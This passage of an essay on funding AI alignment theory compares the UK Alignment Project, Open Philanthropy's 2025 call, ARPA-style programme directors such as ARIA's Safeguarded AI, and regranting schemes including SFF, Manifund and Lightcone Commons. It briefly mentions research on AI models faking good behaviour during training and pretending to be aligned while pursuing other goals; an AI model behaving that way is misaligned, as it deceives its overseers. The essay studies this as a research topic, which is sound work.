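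Bengio is also one of the fund's expert advisers. The institute describes the advisers' job as guiding research focus, and there is no sign that he judged LawZero's application. Still, the overlap shows how hard it is to find judges in this field with no connection to the applicants. A funder that excluded everyone with such a connection would lose much of the expertise it wanted from a panel.

Three projects out of sixty can't show what share of the money went to theory, or whether the call caused any of this work. Bergemann and Morris might have studied AI anyway. But the institute did attract serious theorists from established disciplines, which is what a call organised by discipline is meant to do.

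### The missing second round

A call protects theory only while it is open. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the first awards on 20 February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* and promised a second round that summer. When the fund's website was archived in March, it still gave summer 2026 as the expected reopening date. By mid-August, the UK AI Security Institute said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

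None of the Alignment Project's likely successors fills the same role. At the end of May, the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* described a Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000, a fifth of the Alignment Project's usual maximum. The fund covers topics such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI and accepts other proposals on safe AI, but it does not set out questions for each theoretical discipline. The institute's other scheme, on risks to society and infrastructure, had already closed to applicants. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October the government planned another £120 million for the institute, but the announcement named no new grant programme for alignment.

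Some of the people who ran the Alignment Project have continued to pursue theory elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and other members of its alignment team founded Resolution, a non-profit that combines theory with experiments and plans to automate much of the research. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has funded Resolution, whose *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that part of the money will go to a small regranting budget, some of it for alignment research outside the organisation. That budget could replace a little of what the Alignment Project offered, but Resolution will spend most of the grant on its own staff and computing and has not announced an open call.

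The second round disappeared around the time these people left, but there is no direct evidence that their departures caused it. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving says that he was leaving for family reasons and would remain an adviser to the institute. A theorist who missed the first deadline and spent the spring preparing for the next one had nowhere comparable to apply. This hurts theorists more than experimenters, because a problem that takes years to formulate may not be ready when a fund accepts applications only once, for six weeks.

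### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy instead told applicants which topics it preferred. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical research in 21 areas, with more available if the applications were good enough. Applicants sent a 300-word expression of interest, and staff invited the promising ones to submit a fuller plan. For a small grant, that plan and a short video call would usually be enough for a decision. The request named theoretical topics, but the funder's own staff judged the proposals, without a panel of theorists.

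Eight of the areas were starred as favourites, three had a dagger indicating a high bar, and the other ten had neither. Seven of the eight favourites consist mainly of experiments on language models, such as tests of whether a model fakes good behaviour during training. The eighth, estimating the probability of very rare misbehaviour, is more theoretical. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion conversations, testers who sample a million will almost certainly miss it. Researchers would instead calculate the probability from the model's internal structure.

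Open Philanthropy called this one of its favourite topics for people with strong theoretical backgrounds, and also directed them to a call from Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder. The topic shows that Open Philanthropy's call favoured theory that can be tested. Researchers can check a method for estimating rare events by trying it on events that are common enough to count, but they can't check speculative theory this way.

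Theory about "inductive biases" had neither a star nor a dagger. An inductive bias is a tendency of training to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A theory of these biases might explain when a model will behave well in new situations, or how likely it is to pretend to be aligned while pursuing other goals. Open Philanthropy considered experiments the better way to study present-day models wherever possible. But it accepted that experiments can't answer some questions, because nobody can try every possible input, and that theory may become more necessary as AI improves.

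It required theorists to avoid relying heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic settings, and to check that real neural networks do not commonly violate their claims. It also preferred them to test their ideas regularly, first in small artificial models and then in real language models as early as possible. This is a sensible way to stop theorists from proving results about systems that nobody will build. But applied strictly, the requirement would exclude theorems about AI systems that do not exist yet, even if those systems are the reason for the research. The debate theorems assume debaters far better than present models, so they would have been hard to fit into this category.

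The whole call had a milder condition of the same kind, requiring each project to study language models or offer insights that could plausibly transfer to them. Most formal theory can meet this, since "plausibly" is a loose standard. But someone working on idealised agents would need to argue that future language models will resemble those agents, a disputed claim that the research itself might be meant to settle.

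### The topics with a high bar

Conceptual clarity about AI risk was one of the three dagger topics. Most of Open Philanthropy's examples were arguments about existing research programmes or about how AI might cause a catastrophe. It might also support research into the nature of agency and intelligence, but only from people with a strong record in philosophically difficult fields, and preferably with some connection to experiments. It explained this high bar by saying that the topic had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and added that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones.

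These two reasons call for different remedies. If the topic is intractable, better judges would also reject most proposals, and the high bar saves everyone time. If the problem is a lack of expertise, the funder could look for outside judges. Open Philanthropy's difficulty with MIRI's papers gave it some reason to doubt that this would work, but one review of one institute is weak evidence against expert panels for conceptual work in general.

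Open Philanthropy's warning also applied outside theory. It gave the same two reasons, in almost the same words, for its high bar on designing language models that are easier to understand, which is largely an engineering topic. The third topic marked with a dagger was "moonshots", entirely new approaches to aligning AI that is far more intelligent than people. Open Philanthropy wanted applicants for these to have a record of progress in fields where feedback is limited, as good theorists do. But it also wanted a strong case that the central problems were tractable, with some opportunity for real-world feedback, and a good theorist may be unable to provide that.

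For moonshots, Open Philanthropy was also willing to consider planning grants of three or six months, during which applicants could write out an idea, consult advisers and look for partners. This is useful for someone whose problem is still too vague for a full proposal. But the main call marked moonshots with a dagger, which meant that applicants with a choice should avoid the topic. Open Philanthropy (2025) left the dagger out of the summary it posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, so readers there would have seen an ordinary invitation.

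The daggers, which steered undecided applicants away from conceptual work, are also surprising given Open Philanthropy's own reasons for the call. It doubted that present techniques would keep working far beyond human-level AI and said the problem seemed to require fundamental research towards a more principled theory. It acknowledged that such research often takes years or decades to become useful, but argued for starting anyway because AI might advance slowly, governments or companies might slow it down, or AI assistants might speed up the theory.

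Part of the explanation is that Open Philanthropy's list of topics was, by its own account, biased towards areas familiar to its grant evaluators and not meant to be an objective ranking of importance. Li found that reviewers favour proposals related to their own work, and the same preference could affect the call itself, before any proposals arrived. A theorist in an area the evaluators didn't know would see no suitable topic, or one marked with a dagger, and might not apply. The funder would then receive few good proposals in that area and have little reason to hire someone who understood it.

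Open Philanthropy deserves some credit for saying this openly. A philosopher who read the call could judge her chances before spending weeks on a proposal, whereas the Alignment Project invited everyone and rejected more than 700 applicants. Open Philanthropy also promised to fund some research outside its 21 listed areas, though it gave those areas priority. But even an honest warning discourages people from applying, and the funder can't find out whether a few of them had better ideas than the people who applied.

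### Would a panel for theory alone help?

Neither funder gave theory its own panel or a reserved share of the money. The Alignment Project came closer, since it organised its call by discipline and used expert reviewers, who may well have had the right background for each shortlisted proposal. But theory still had to compete with experiments for the same funds under the same five criteria. Open Philanthropy made its preferences clear and left the decisions to staff who said they might be unable to judge some of the theory. The two funders' experience therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how a call can attract or discourage theorists, but almost none about how theory would fare if judges compared it only with other theory.

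A funder could easily reserve part of its budget for theory. The Alignment Project's average grant was about £450,000, so £5 million set aside for theory would have paid for about eleven projects, however well experimental proposals scored. This would have made a difference only if fewer than eleven theory projects would otherwise have won. For formal theory, the funder could fill the panel with complexity theorists, economists and other specialists, plus a few alignment researchers to judge whether the proposals' assumptions matter.

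Funders would need to set aside part of the theory budget for conceptual work. Otherwise, a panel with £5 million for "theory" could spend all of it on theorems, which its members can check, and still meet its remit. A separate conceptual panel would need members who disagree about what the central problems are, because a panel from one school of thought would probably fund that school. It would also need golden tickets or a similar mechanism, since members who disagree that deeply are unlikely to give any proposal a high average score.

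## What changes when one programme director decides?

DARPA, which the US government set up in 1958, avoids panel disagreements by letting one person choose. It hires scientists and engineers for a few years and gives each a programme to run. As Goldstein and Kearney (2024) explain in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, these programme managers may ask outside experts about a proposal but don't have to follow their advice.

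### The director's powers

A programme usually starts with a thesis. The director describes something nobody can yet do, argues that it has become possible, and says what would count as success. She then invites proposals and picks projects that approach the goal in different ways. Once work begins, she can change a project's aims, move money to a team that is doing better, or stop a project.

For a theorist, the director's power to change a project's aims may matter most. Suppose a mathematician finds after six months that the property she promised to prove does not hold, but a weaker one does and is more useful. An ordinary project grant may require her to keep working on the original problem or report a failure, but under a programme director she can change the aim by convincing one person who already knows the work.

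The director's term is deliberately short. Plans for a US health agency modelled on DARPA included limited terms to maintain a sense of urgency, according to The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors*. A director who will soon leave also has no career at the agency to protect, so she has less reason to make safe choices. But her term can end long before anyone can tell whether a theory is useful, and her successor may want to fund something else.

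DARPA's early work on the internet and satellite navigation, which its supporters often cite, is weak evidence of how well its managers choose projects, because people remember the successes and forget the programmes that produced nothing. The managers can also fund projects without outside reviews, so researchers usually can't compare the managers' choices with those of a panel.

### ARPA-E's low-scoring winners

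ARPA-E, an energy agency that Congress modelled on DARPA, makes it possible to compare programme directors' choices with outside reviews. It collects outside reviews of every full proposal, but a programme director decides which proposals to recommend, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. Directors serve renewable three-year terms, according to the US National Academies.

Goldstein and Kearney obtained the scores of 1,216 proposals that the agency received between 2009 and 2015. Each proposal had three reviews on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the directors selected 31 per cent. To find out how often the directors departed from the reviewers, Goldstein and Kearney compared the directors' choices with a ranking by average score. In a programme on batteries for electric cars, for example, the director chose 9 of 74 proposals. Goldstein and Kearney call a chosen proposal "promoted"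 if its average score was not among the nine highest, because it would have lost under ordinary review.

Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 per cent were promoted, meaning that a ranked list would have rejected them. If the directors had ignored the scores completely, the figure would have been closer to 69 per cent, so they took some notice of the reviewers.

They also tended to favour proposals that divided the reviewers. Among proposals with the same average score, an increase of one standard deviation in disagreement went with a rise of about 6 percentage points in the chance of selection. The same increase in the average score went with a rise of about 17 points. The biomedical scientists in Carson and colleagues' study gave the average similar weight, but for them the same increase in disagreement went with a rise of only 1.8 points. This comparison is rough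 because the two studies measured disagreement differently. The ARPA-E result also loses statistical significance when proposals with fewer than three reviews are excluded.

The evidence about enthusiastic reviewers is stronger. Goldstein and Kearney considered each proposal's highest and lowest scores together and found that a high top score made selection more likely, while a low bottom score made almost no difference. This held when they left out the proposals with few reviews. The directors treated one reviewer's high score much like a golden ticket, though they could still reject the proposal.

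Goldstein and Kearney found little evidence that programme directors favoured novelty. Proposals that reviewers called "novel" or "risky" were not significantly more likely to win than others with the same average score. Proposals called "creative" were, but this could be due to chance, since the study tested fifteen words and "creative" appeared in only 2 per cent of reviews.

The promoted projects did about as well as the rest. Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each project had led to a publication, a patent application or some commercial progress, such as private investment. Projects with low average scores were 5.5 percentage points less likely to have a publication and 2.6 points more likely to have a patent application, but neither difference is statistically significant. With so few projects, the true difference in publication rates could plausibly be anywhere from 20 points lower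 to 9 points higher. Projects that had received at least one very low score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, which suggests that harsh reviewers were sometimes right.

The results may have been so similar because the directors saw strengths that most reviewers missed, or because neither the directors nor the reviewers could predict much, in which case a lottery among respectable proposals would have worked equally well. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how the high-scoring proposals that the directors turned down would have fared, and Goldstein and Kearney had no data on how those proposals turned out. They also stress that transforming an energy system takes decades, while the oldest projects they studied had begun only six years before the study ended.

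According to the National Academies, ARPA-E's directors continued to change projects' milestones, budgets and timetables after choosing them. The average project in Goldstein and Kearney's data ran for 2.7 years instead of the planned 2.2. It's therefore hard to separate the value of choosing projects well from the value of managing them well afterwards.

### Does the model suit theory?

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research: Promises and Challenges of the “ARPA Model”*, argue that the design suits only some research. The research should serve a mission, and the technology should be at the start of an S-curve, where performance improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The existing innovation system should also be inefficient, leaving useful work undone. The agency needs flexible administration and directors with the authority to design programmes,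 select projects and manage them.

Alignment theory has a mission, is at an early stage and, if the complaints about ordinary review are right, is funded inefficiently. But placing it on an S-curve requires a measure of progress. The battery director at ARPA-E set a target of at most $250 per kilowatt-hour when $800 to $1,200 was typical, and could use it to tell whether a team was getting closer. Formal theory sometimes offers a rough equivalent, such as a theorem that covers more problems or needs fewer assumptions. A director of conceptual work would have no such measure and would have to trust her own sense of progress.

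The model also gives researchers less freedom. In slides for a 2019 talk, Fuchs contrasts DARPA with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which lets investigators start from their own ideas and decide how to pursue them. At DARPA, the mission guides the ideas and the staff have power over the projects. A director will support a theorist whose question fits the director's thesis, but may offer nothing to one whose equally good question falls outside it.

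### ARIA's bet on mathematics

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) applied the design to AI safety in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its first director, David Dalrymple, was a software engineer who had spent five years working out how mathematics could make AI trustworthy. In the programme's thesis, Dalrymple (2024) argued that testing an AI system can reveal dangers but can't show that none remain, since testers can try only a limited number of situations. He proposed having AI systems prove that they were safe.

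Suppose an AI system will control part of an electricity grid. Engineers and AI assistants first write a mathematical model of the grid, including what they don't know about it. They set a limit on harm, such as a maximum probability of a blackout that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller stays within the limit, and a simple program checks the proof. If the proof fails for some situation, a more cautious backup controller can take over. Dalrymple called the whole arrangement a "gatekeeper".

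Nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. But people still have to trust the model of the grid. If the engineers have left out a way for the grid to fail, even a perfect proof gives no protection against it. Dalrymple's answer was to make models that human experts could inspect, which required a mathematical language that could describe very different systems and combine them.

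Dalrymple divided the programme into three parts. The first would develop the theory and turn it into software tools. In the second, machine-learning researchers would train AI systems to write models, find proofs and control machines safely. The third would test everything in real applications such as power grids and clinical trials. He hoped that success would persuade governments to use superhuman AI only inside systems with safety guarantees. He thought this could work if the method was ready within fifteen years and delivered more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

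### How ARIA chose theorists

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for theory proposals, offered up to £3.5 million for the first year. Dalrymple, the programme director, began with theory because most of the thesis depended on it. Applicants had to name a problem that might be critical to the common language, but they didn't need a complete plan for reaching it. ARIA accepted that a problem might turn out to be badly stated or impossible to solve, and let teams switch to another after talking to Dalrymple. He expected that some might switch every few months.

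The call dealt sensibly with the lack of early results. ARIA's answers to applicants' questions explained that applicants should state the theorems they hoped to prove and compare two or three possible approaches, but could leave open which was best. This lets a theorist show good judgement before she has any results. After the awards, the researchers would rate one another twice a year in a confidential survey, and ARIA would ask whether other teams were using their work.

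Outside experts reviewed the proposals, but the director led the selection and had to justify his choices inside the agency. ARIA expected proposals to be very strong on some criteria and weaker on others, so the hypothetical philosopher who scored 5 for innovation but 2 for feasibility and actionability could have had a chance. But the call required formal criteria that someone could in principle enter into a proof checker, so she would first have had to turn her question about agency into mathematics.

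ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 theory awards. Its *Safeguarded AI* web page now lists 22 theory projects, 15 as active and 7 as closed. Many use category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine. Most of the project leaders work at universities, but two are independent researchers. One of the two, David Corfield, leads "Philosophical Applied Category Theory". Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety" is probably the project closest to agent foundations.

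ARIA also estimated £1.9 million for a second phase of theory. Together with the first year's maximum of £3.5 million, that makes £5.4 million, or about 9 per cent of the programme. These are planning figures, not a total of the awards. The University of Oxford reported £682,000, £234,000 and £85,000 for its three theory projects. If all 22 projects shared the first year's maximum, the other 19 would have averaged about £130,000 each, enough for a small team but not for a new institute.

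### How the programme changed course

In 2025 ARIA ran a competition for the machine-learning part of the programme, in which it planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recounts telling two colleagues shortly before the proposals were due that he would more likely than not select nobody.

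Dalrymple's reason was the speed of AI progress. Each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, showed the same. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities that ARIA was about to pay a special team to develop. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they shouldn't stop the competition at once. Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

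Dalrymple then widened the plans for the toolkit, which had focused on machines and physical systems under AI control, to include software, computer hardware, groups of AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof that it works, which could protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. About a decade earlier, a DARPA programme led by Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, had shown that verified software could withstand attack. Such proofs took enormous effort, which AI might now reduce.

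ARIA then changed the programme's applications. It cancelled a planned second call for physical systems such as power grids and made cybersecurity the main focus, though existing projects could finish. Around the same time, Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director. She had helped to run the programme since before it began, so she already knew the researchers' work. ARIA said that the contracts, funding and objectives of the theory and tooling teams would not change.

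In May 2026 Ammann published a second thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*. She confirmed that the £18 million would go to theory and tools. She also attributed the new direction to the fact that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. She kept the search for a common mathematical language, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

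ARIA has since announced eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million between them. They include work on containing AI agents and on code that runs on millions of Android devices. The agency accepts further proposals on a rolling basis. ARIA says that the teams will work in eight-week cycles and that a separate team will attack each system they claim to have verified.

| Part of the programme | Original plan | After the change |
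|---|---|---|
| Theory | Up to £3.5 million in the first year and about £1.9 million in the second phase | Same contracts, with the common language still the goal |
| Software tools | A modelling language, a proof checker and interfaces for human experts | A broader toolkit, with an extra £18 million for theory and tools together |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | Cancelled |
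| Applications | Mainly physical systems, such as power grids | Cybersecurity first, with £22 million for eight projects |

### Was this good for theory?

Dalrymple's authority probably helped some of these theorists. An ordinary panel would have had to compare a philosophical project in category theory with experiments that promised results within a year. Dalrymple could fund the project because it might contribute to a language he wanted to exist. He could also spread the risk over 22 projects.

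But nobody outside ARIA can tell how many of the 22 a panel would have refused. Many of the leaders hold university posts in established parts of mathematics and computer science, and some might have won ordinary grants. ARIA could help settle this by publishing anonymous reviewer scores for all the theory proposals, so that others could repeat Goldstein and Kearney's analysis. If nearly all the winners had high scores, the director's authority made little difference to which proposals won.

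A single programme director can give a neglected theory a chance, but a field that relies on one director gets only the theory that director favours. A conventional research council would probably not have committed as much as ARIA did to one engineer's plan for proving AI systems safe. But the plan excluded a great deal of theory. ARIA warned that it was unlikely to support work that fitted badly with probability or causal models, and it wanted every project to serve the programme's common language. A complexity theorist working on debate would have struggled to qualify.

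ARIA cancelled machine learning work and moved its £18 million to the part of the programme that includes theory, though it hasn't said how much of it the theorists received. It did not take money from theory to pay for nearer applications. Seven theory projects have closed, including Kosoy's, but the first phase was always due to end in September 2025, and ARIA had planned to concentrate on a single solution after that. Ammann has not simply removed the most philosophical work, since Corfield's project is still active.

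The purpose of the theory has changed. Dalrymple originally wanted guarantees about powerful AI systems acting in the world. A verified firewall can protect a power station against an attacker who uses AI, but it can't show whether an AI system has the aims its developers intended. One of the programme's open questions, according to Ammann, is whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. So the programme relies partly on other researchers to solve alignment, at least well enough for AI assistants to be useful.

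Dalrymple said he chose cybersecurity partly because it gives faster feedback. This is also the usual argument for preferring experiments to speculative theory, and he accepted it even though he was free to ignore it. A director who doesn't have to convince a panel still faces time pressure. If she believes that powerful AI will arrive soon, she can shift a whole programme towards quick results faster than any panel could.

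Stopping the competition looks reasonable. If Dalrymple was right about commercial models, £18 million would have bought something that was coming anyway, and a longer competition would have wasted more of the applicants' time. A panel bound by a published timetable might well have gone ahead. But teams had already spent months preparing for an award that ARIA never made, and others may now be slower to commit to its calls. This matters particularly for theorists, who may need to leave a secure post or spend a year learning a new field before they can contribute.

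### One other signature

Coefficient Giving adopted a weaker form of individual choice in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The funder wanted to make decisions faster and leave more of them to the staff who know most about each grant.

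Requiring fewer approvals can help an unusual proposal even if nobody becomes more willing to take risks. Suppose a grantmaker likes a theory project, and each colleague who must approve it has an independent 50% chance of saying yes. The project has a one in eight chance if three colleagues must agree, and a one in two chance if only one must. In practice, colleagues influence one another and hold similar opinions, so the gain would be smaller.

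The grantmaker still has much less power than a programme director. One colleague can refuse the grant, whereas a regrantor needs nobody's approval. The new rule also doesn't cover redirecting projects after the award. It changes how the funder approves proposals but not which ones it looks for, since nobody has to write a thesis or build a set of projects around it.

One early example favours theory. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medallist, set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The decision came 12 days after the first conversation. But a Fields Medal is about as easy to recognise as a credential can be, and a slower process would probably have approved him too. An unknown philosopher with a promising account of agency and no prizes would be a harder test of the rule.

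Such a person may struggle even to get a proposal investigated. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work, and it has been making larger grants, including $160 million for Resolution. If a $100,000 theory proposal and a $10 million expansion of an established organisation each take a grantmaker a week to assess, she has good reason to choose the expansion. The funder also says it is hurrying partly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, which counts against slow theory.

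In its 2025 call, the same funder had doubted whether its staff could tell good conceptual proposals from misguided ones. Two people without that ability can approve a grant faster than five, but they won't necessarily choose better. The funder could hire a grantmaker who knows the field well, and under the new rule she would have to persuade only one colleague.

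## Can many independent small grantmakers reach what large funders decline?

A grantmaker with her own budget has no colleagues to persuade. Suppose ten such grantmakers each have a 10 per cent chance of liking a particular theory project. If they judge independently, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them will fund it. If the same ten people sat on a committee that required six votes, the project's chance would fall to about one in 7,000. A programme director at an institution also decides alone, but a theorist she turns down may have nowhere else to apply, whereas a theorist turned down by one of the ten can still ask the other nine.

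Having many independent grantmakers also makes bad projects more likely to get funded, since only one grantmaker has to misjudge them. And ten grantmakers who know the same people and read the same essays may act more like two or three independent ones.

### How the S-process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It recruits evaluators, called recommenders, to state how valuable it would be to give each applicant another dollar, depending on how much the applicant has already received. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), an algorithm then goes through the recommenders in turn, allocating money to the applicant for whom each recommender values the next dollar most. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their figures until the last meeting. Tallinn decides how much to rely on each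 recommender and can adjust the final amounts. SFF calls this the S-process, short for "simulation process".

Suppose two recommenders, Ada and Ben, each have $100,000 to give away in $50,000 portions. They score each portion out of 10 for what it would achieve. A second portion to the same applicant is worth less than the first, because applicants spend the first on whatever matters most.

| Applicant | Ada's scores (first portion, second portion) | Ben's scores | Average |
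|---|---|---|---|
| Testing lab | 10, 8 | 10, 5 | 10, 6.5 |
| Training course | 9, 6 | 6, 4 | 7.5, 5 |
| Theorist | 0, 0 | 8, 6 | 4, 3 |

Ada goes first and funds the lab. Ben likes the lab just as much, but it already has its first portion and he scores a second portion at only 5, so he funds the theorist. Ada then funds the training course, and Ben gives the theorist a second portion. The theorist ends up with $100,000, although Ada thinks the theorist's work is worthless. If Ben had gone first, he would have started with the lab and the theorist would have received $50,000. Smaller portions would make the order matter less.

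A panel that averaged the scores would have given the theorist nothing and spent the whole $200,000 on two portions each for the lab and the course. Even the second portion for the course averages 5, while the theorist's first averages 4. SFF intends this difference, having designed the S-process to favour projects "that at least one Recommender is excited to fund".

The theorist still has to get Ben's attention. For its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) guaranteed consideration only to applicants who had already won a speculation grant, an early award that trusted individuals can approve. Independent researchers also needed a charity to receive the money for them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports that recommenders dealt with over 200 applications even after this filter. SFF expects them to spend about 30 hours, or at most about nine minutes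 per application. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has taken part in four rounds, has sometimes spent several times that many hours and still felt short of time. Nobody can learn an unfamiliar formalism in nine minutes, so a theorist does best if a recommender already knows her work.

### Regrantors who decide alone and in public

Manifund, a non-profit, gives AI safety specialists, called regrantors, their own budgets. Each regrantor can recommend grants without the others' agreement, and Manifund reviews the recommendations and pays the grants. Manifund (2025) argues that this encourages more speculative grants and avoids the problems of review by committee. Regrantors can also approach people who have not applied, which suits a theorist who doesn't yet have a project to describe in an application.

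Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million, or about $15,000 per grant. Regrantors often publish their reasons beside the grant. Their tastes vary widely. One, Gavin Leech, gave $97,000 to a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI and $10,000 to a theory project on virtue-ethical rationality.

Manifund's strongest example is Timaeus, a group that develops a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn. Its first funding was $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. In *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Manifund treats these early grants like shares in a company and calculates that their value has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than its entire regranting budget to date.

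That calculation measures how much money the group later attracted, not how much its research reduced risk. Coefficient Giving was also paying for the rest of Resolution. And with more than 300 grants to choose from, Manifund could probably have found an impressive example even if its regrantors chose no better than anyone else. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, makes a more modest claim for Manifund, that its regrantors were the group's first funders, though others gave more. Being first may matter more to a new theory group than the amount given.

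### Lightcone Commons

In 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind the forum LessWrong, opened a version of the S-process to other donors. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected about $20 million for the first round, with another round every three months. Donors can choose projects themselves or rely on evaluators, who list projects in the order they would fund them. Nobody can veto another backer's grant. If one backer would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the second backer pays the remaining $50,000.

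Evaluators are allowed to ignore applications outside their field. This helps theory because an evaluator who understands agent foundations can spend all her hours on it. The first group includes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, so at least some evaluators know that literature well. Recommendations from the first round are due around 23 October 2026.

Lightcone Commons also lets donors appoint direct grantors, who can make grants without waiting for a round. Suppose a direct grantor gives a theorist $10,000. If the evaluators later recommend money for the same theorist, the first $10,000 goes back to the grantor, who can spend it again. This lets her take risks early, but it also rewards her for predicting what the evaluators will like. A grantor who backs theorists the evaluators don't recommend will run out of money unless her donor refills her budget.

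The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants mainly to individuals and new projects, is putting about $2 million into the first round. It is a natural place for independent theorists to apply, since they may have no institution behind them. But the fund has not published a list of payouts for a long time, so outsiders can't tell how much theory it has supported recently. Lightcone Commons has copied the fund's recent applications into its own system, where other evaluators can read them, so a theorist the fund rejects now has more chances of finding a backer.

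But a shared platform may make the backers less independent. Habryka encourages evaluators to read and criticise one another's assessments. An evaluator who reads harsher assessments may lower her own, as reviewers did in Lane and colleagues' study, unless she decides her funding order before reading them.

### One regrantor's strategy

In August 2026, an anonymous regrantor whom a private donor had brought into Lightcone Commons posted *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*. The post shows how far one person's taste can differ from a large funder's. The regrantor wants technical work ambitious enough that it might apply even to AI far more capable than people. Examples include John Wentworth's research, Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical programme and some of the work at Resolution. The regrantor is mostly uninterested in model testing or interpretability, and wants to prepare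 as well for a future in which AI arrives later and theorists have more time.

The regrantor is also wary of machine learning theory that has no clear route to aligning superintelligence, because such work might make AI more capable without making it safer. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy leaned instead towards theory that researchers could test on real models. One of these funders might therefore want a theorist whom the other rejects, which is the main attraction of having several funders.

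The regrantor is happy to support highly competent people without a plan who are confused about what to do and will use the time to work it out. The regrantor prefers people already seen "doing good things in the wild" to people with good applications, and has usually had at least a short call with someone before funding them. Most grants will be below $50,000 unless more donors contribute.

The philosopher who wants to know when several AI systems count as one agent could do well with the regrantor, since she wouldn't have to promise a definition by next autumn. But the regrantor is mostly not excited by academics who reject or haven't considered the arguments about superintelligence, and promises to read applications that contain the terms "superintelligence risk" or "superintelligence alignment". If she came to the question through the law of corporate responsibility and used neither term,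 the regrantor might never read her application.

### Which theorists received money

None of these funders labels its grants as theory, so any list of theory grants depends on judging what the recipients mainly do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) figures below come from its 2023 page and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The 2023 figures include awards from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme that Lightcone Infrastructure ran, also largely with Tallinn's money.

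| Recipient | Route | Date | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | SFF and Lightspeed | 2023 | $713,000 |
| ALTER, host of Kosoy's programme | Lightspeed | 2023 | $339,900 |
| James Payor | Lightspeed | 2023 | $266,000 |
| Jha, agent foundations | Lightspeed | 2023 | $100,400 |
| Timaeus | Manifund | August 2023 | $143,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | SFF | 2025 | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | SFF | 2025 | $258,000 |
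| Agent Foundations Field Network (two awards) | SFF | 2025 | $244,000 |
| David Lorell | SFF | 2025 | $230,000 |
| James Payor | SFF | 2025 | $210,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | SFF | 2025 | $140,000 |
| Virtue-ethical rationality | Manifund | May 2025 | $10,000 |
| Acausal research | Manifund | June 2025 to January 2026 | $80,000 |
| Groundless Alignment Residency | Manifund | October 2025 | $15,000 |
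| Standalone world-models | Manifund | November 2025 | $40,000 |

The acausal research project, which studies how AI systems might affect agents they never communicate with, is among the most speculative work in alignment. Three regrantors supported it. SFF gave the project's theorists larger sums, and its 2025 grants were for general support, so the theorists could change their projects without needing approval.

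SFF's 2025 round offers a way to check whether theorists needed a lone champion. Besides its twelve human recommenders, the fund created a simulated one, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which allocated money by their average values. It supplied about 10 per cent of the money in the whole round, but about 21 per cent of the money for that year's seven SFF theory awards in the table. Most of these awards also drew money from two separate tracks of human recommenders. The recommenders' average opinion was fairly favourable to agent foundations.

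But the group included Soares and another of MIRI's leaders, so its average opinion is weak evidence of what a panel at a large funder would have done. Tallinn may have helped theorists mainly by choosing recommenders who took their work seriously, and less through the algorithm.

PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, comes closer to the case of Ada and Ben. A single track with three recommenders supplied nearly all of its $1,014,000. However, $994,000 of that was a matching pledge, so Tallinn would pay only as much as PIBBSS raised elsewhere. Applicants who accepted such pledges were evaluated more favourably, but PIBBSS still had to persuade other donors.

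### What a refusal reveals

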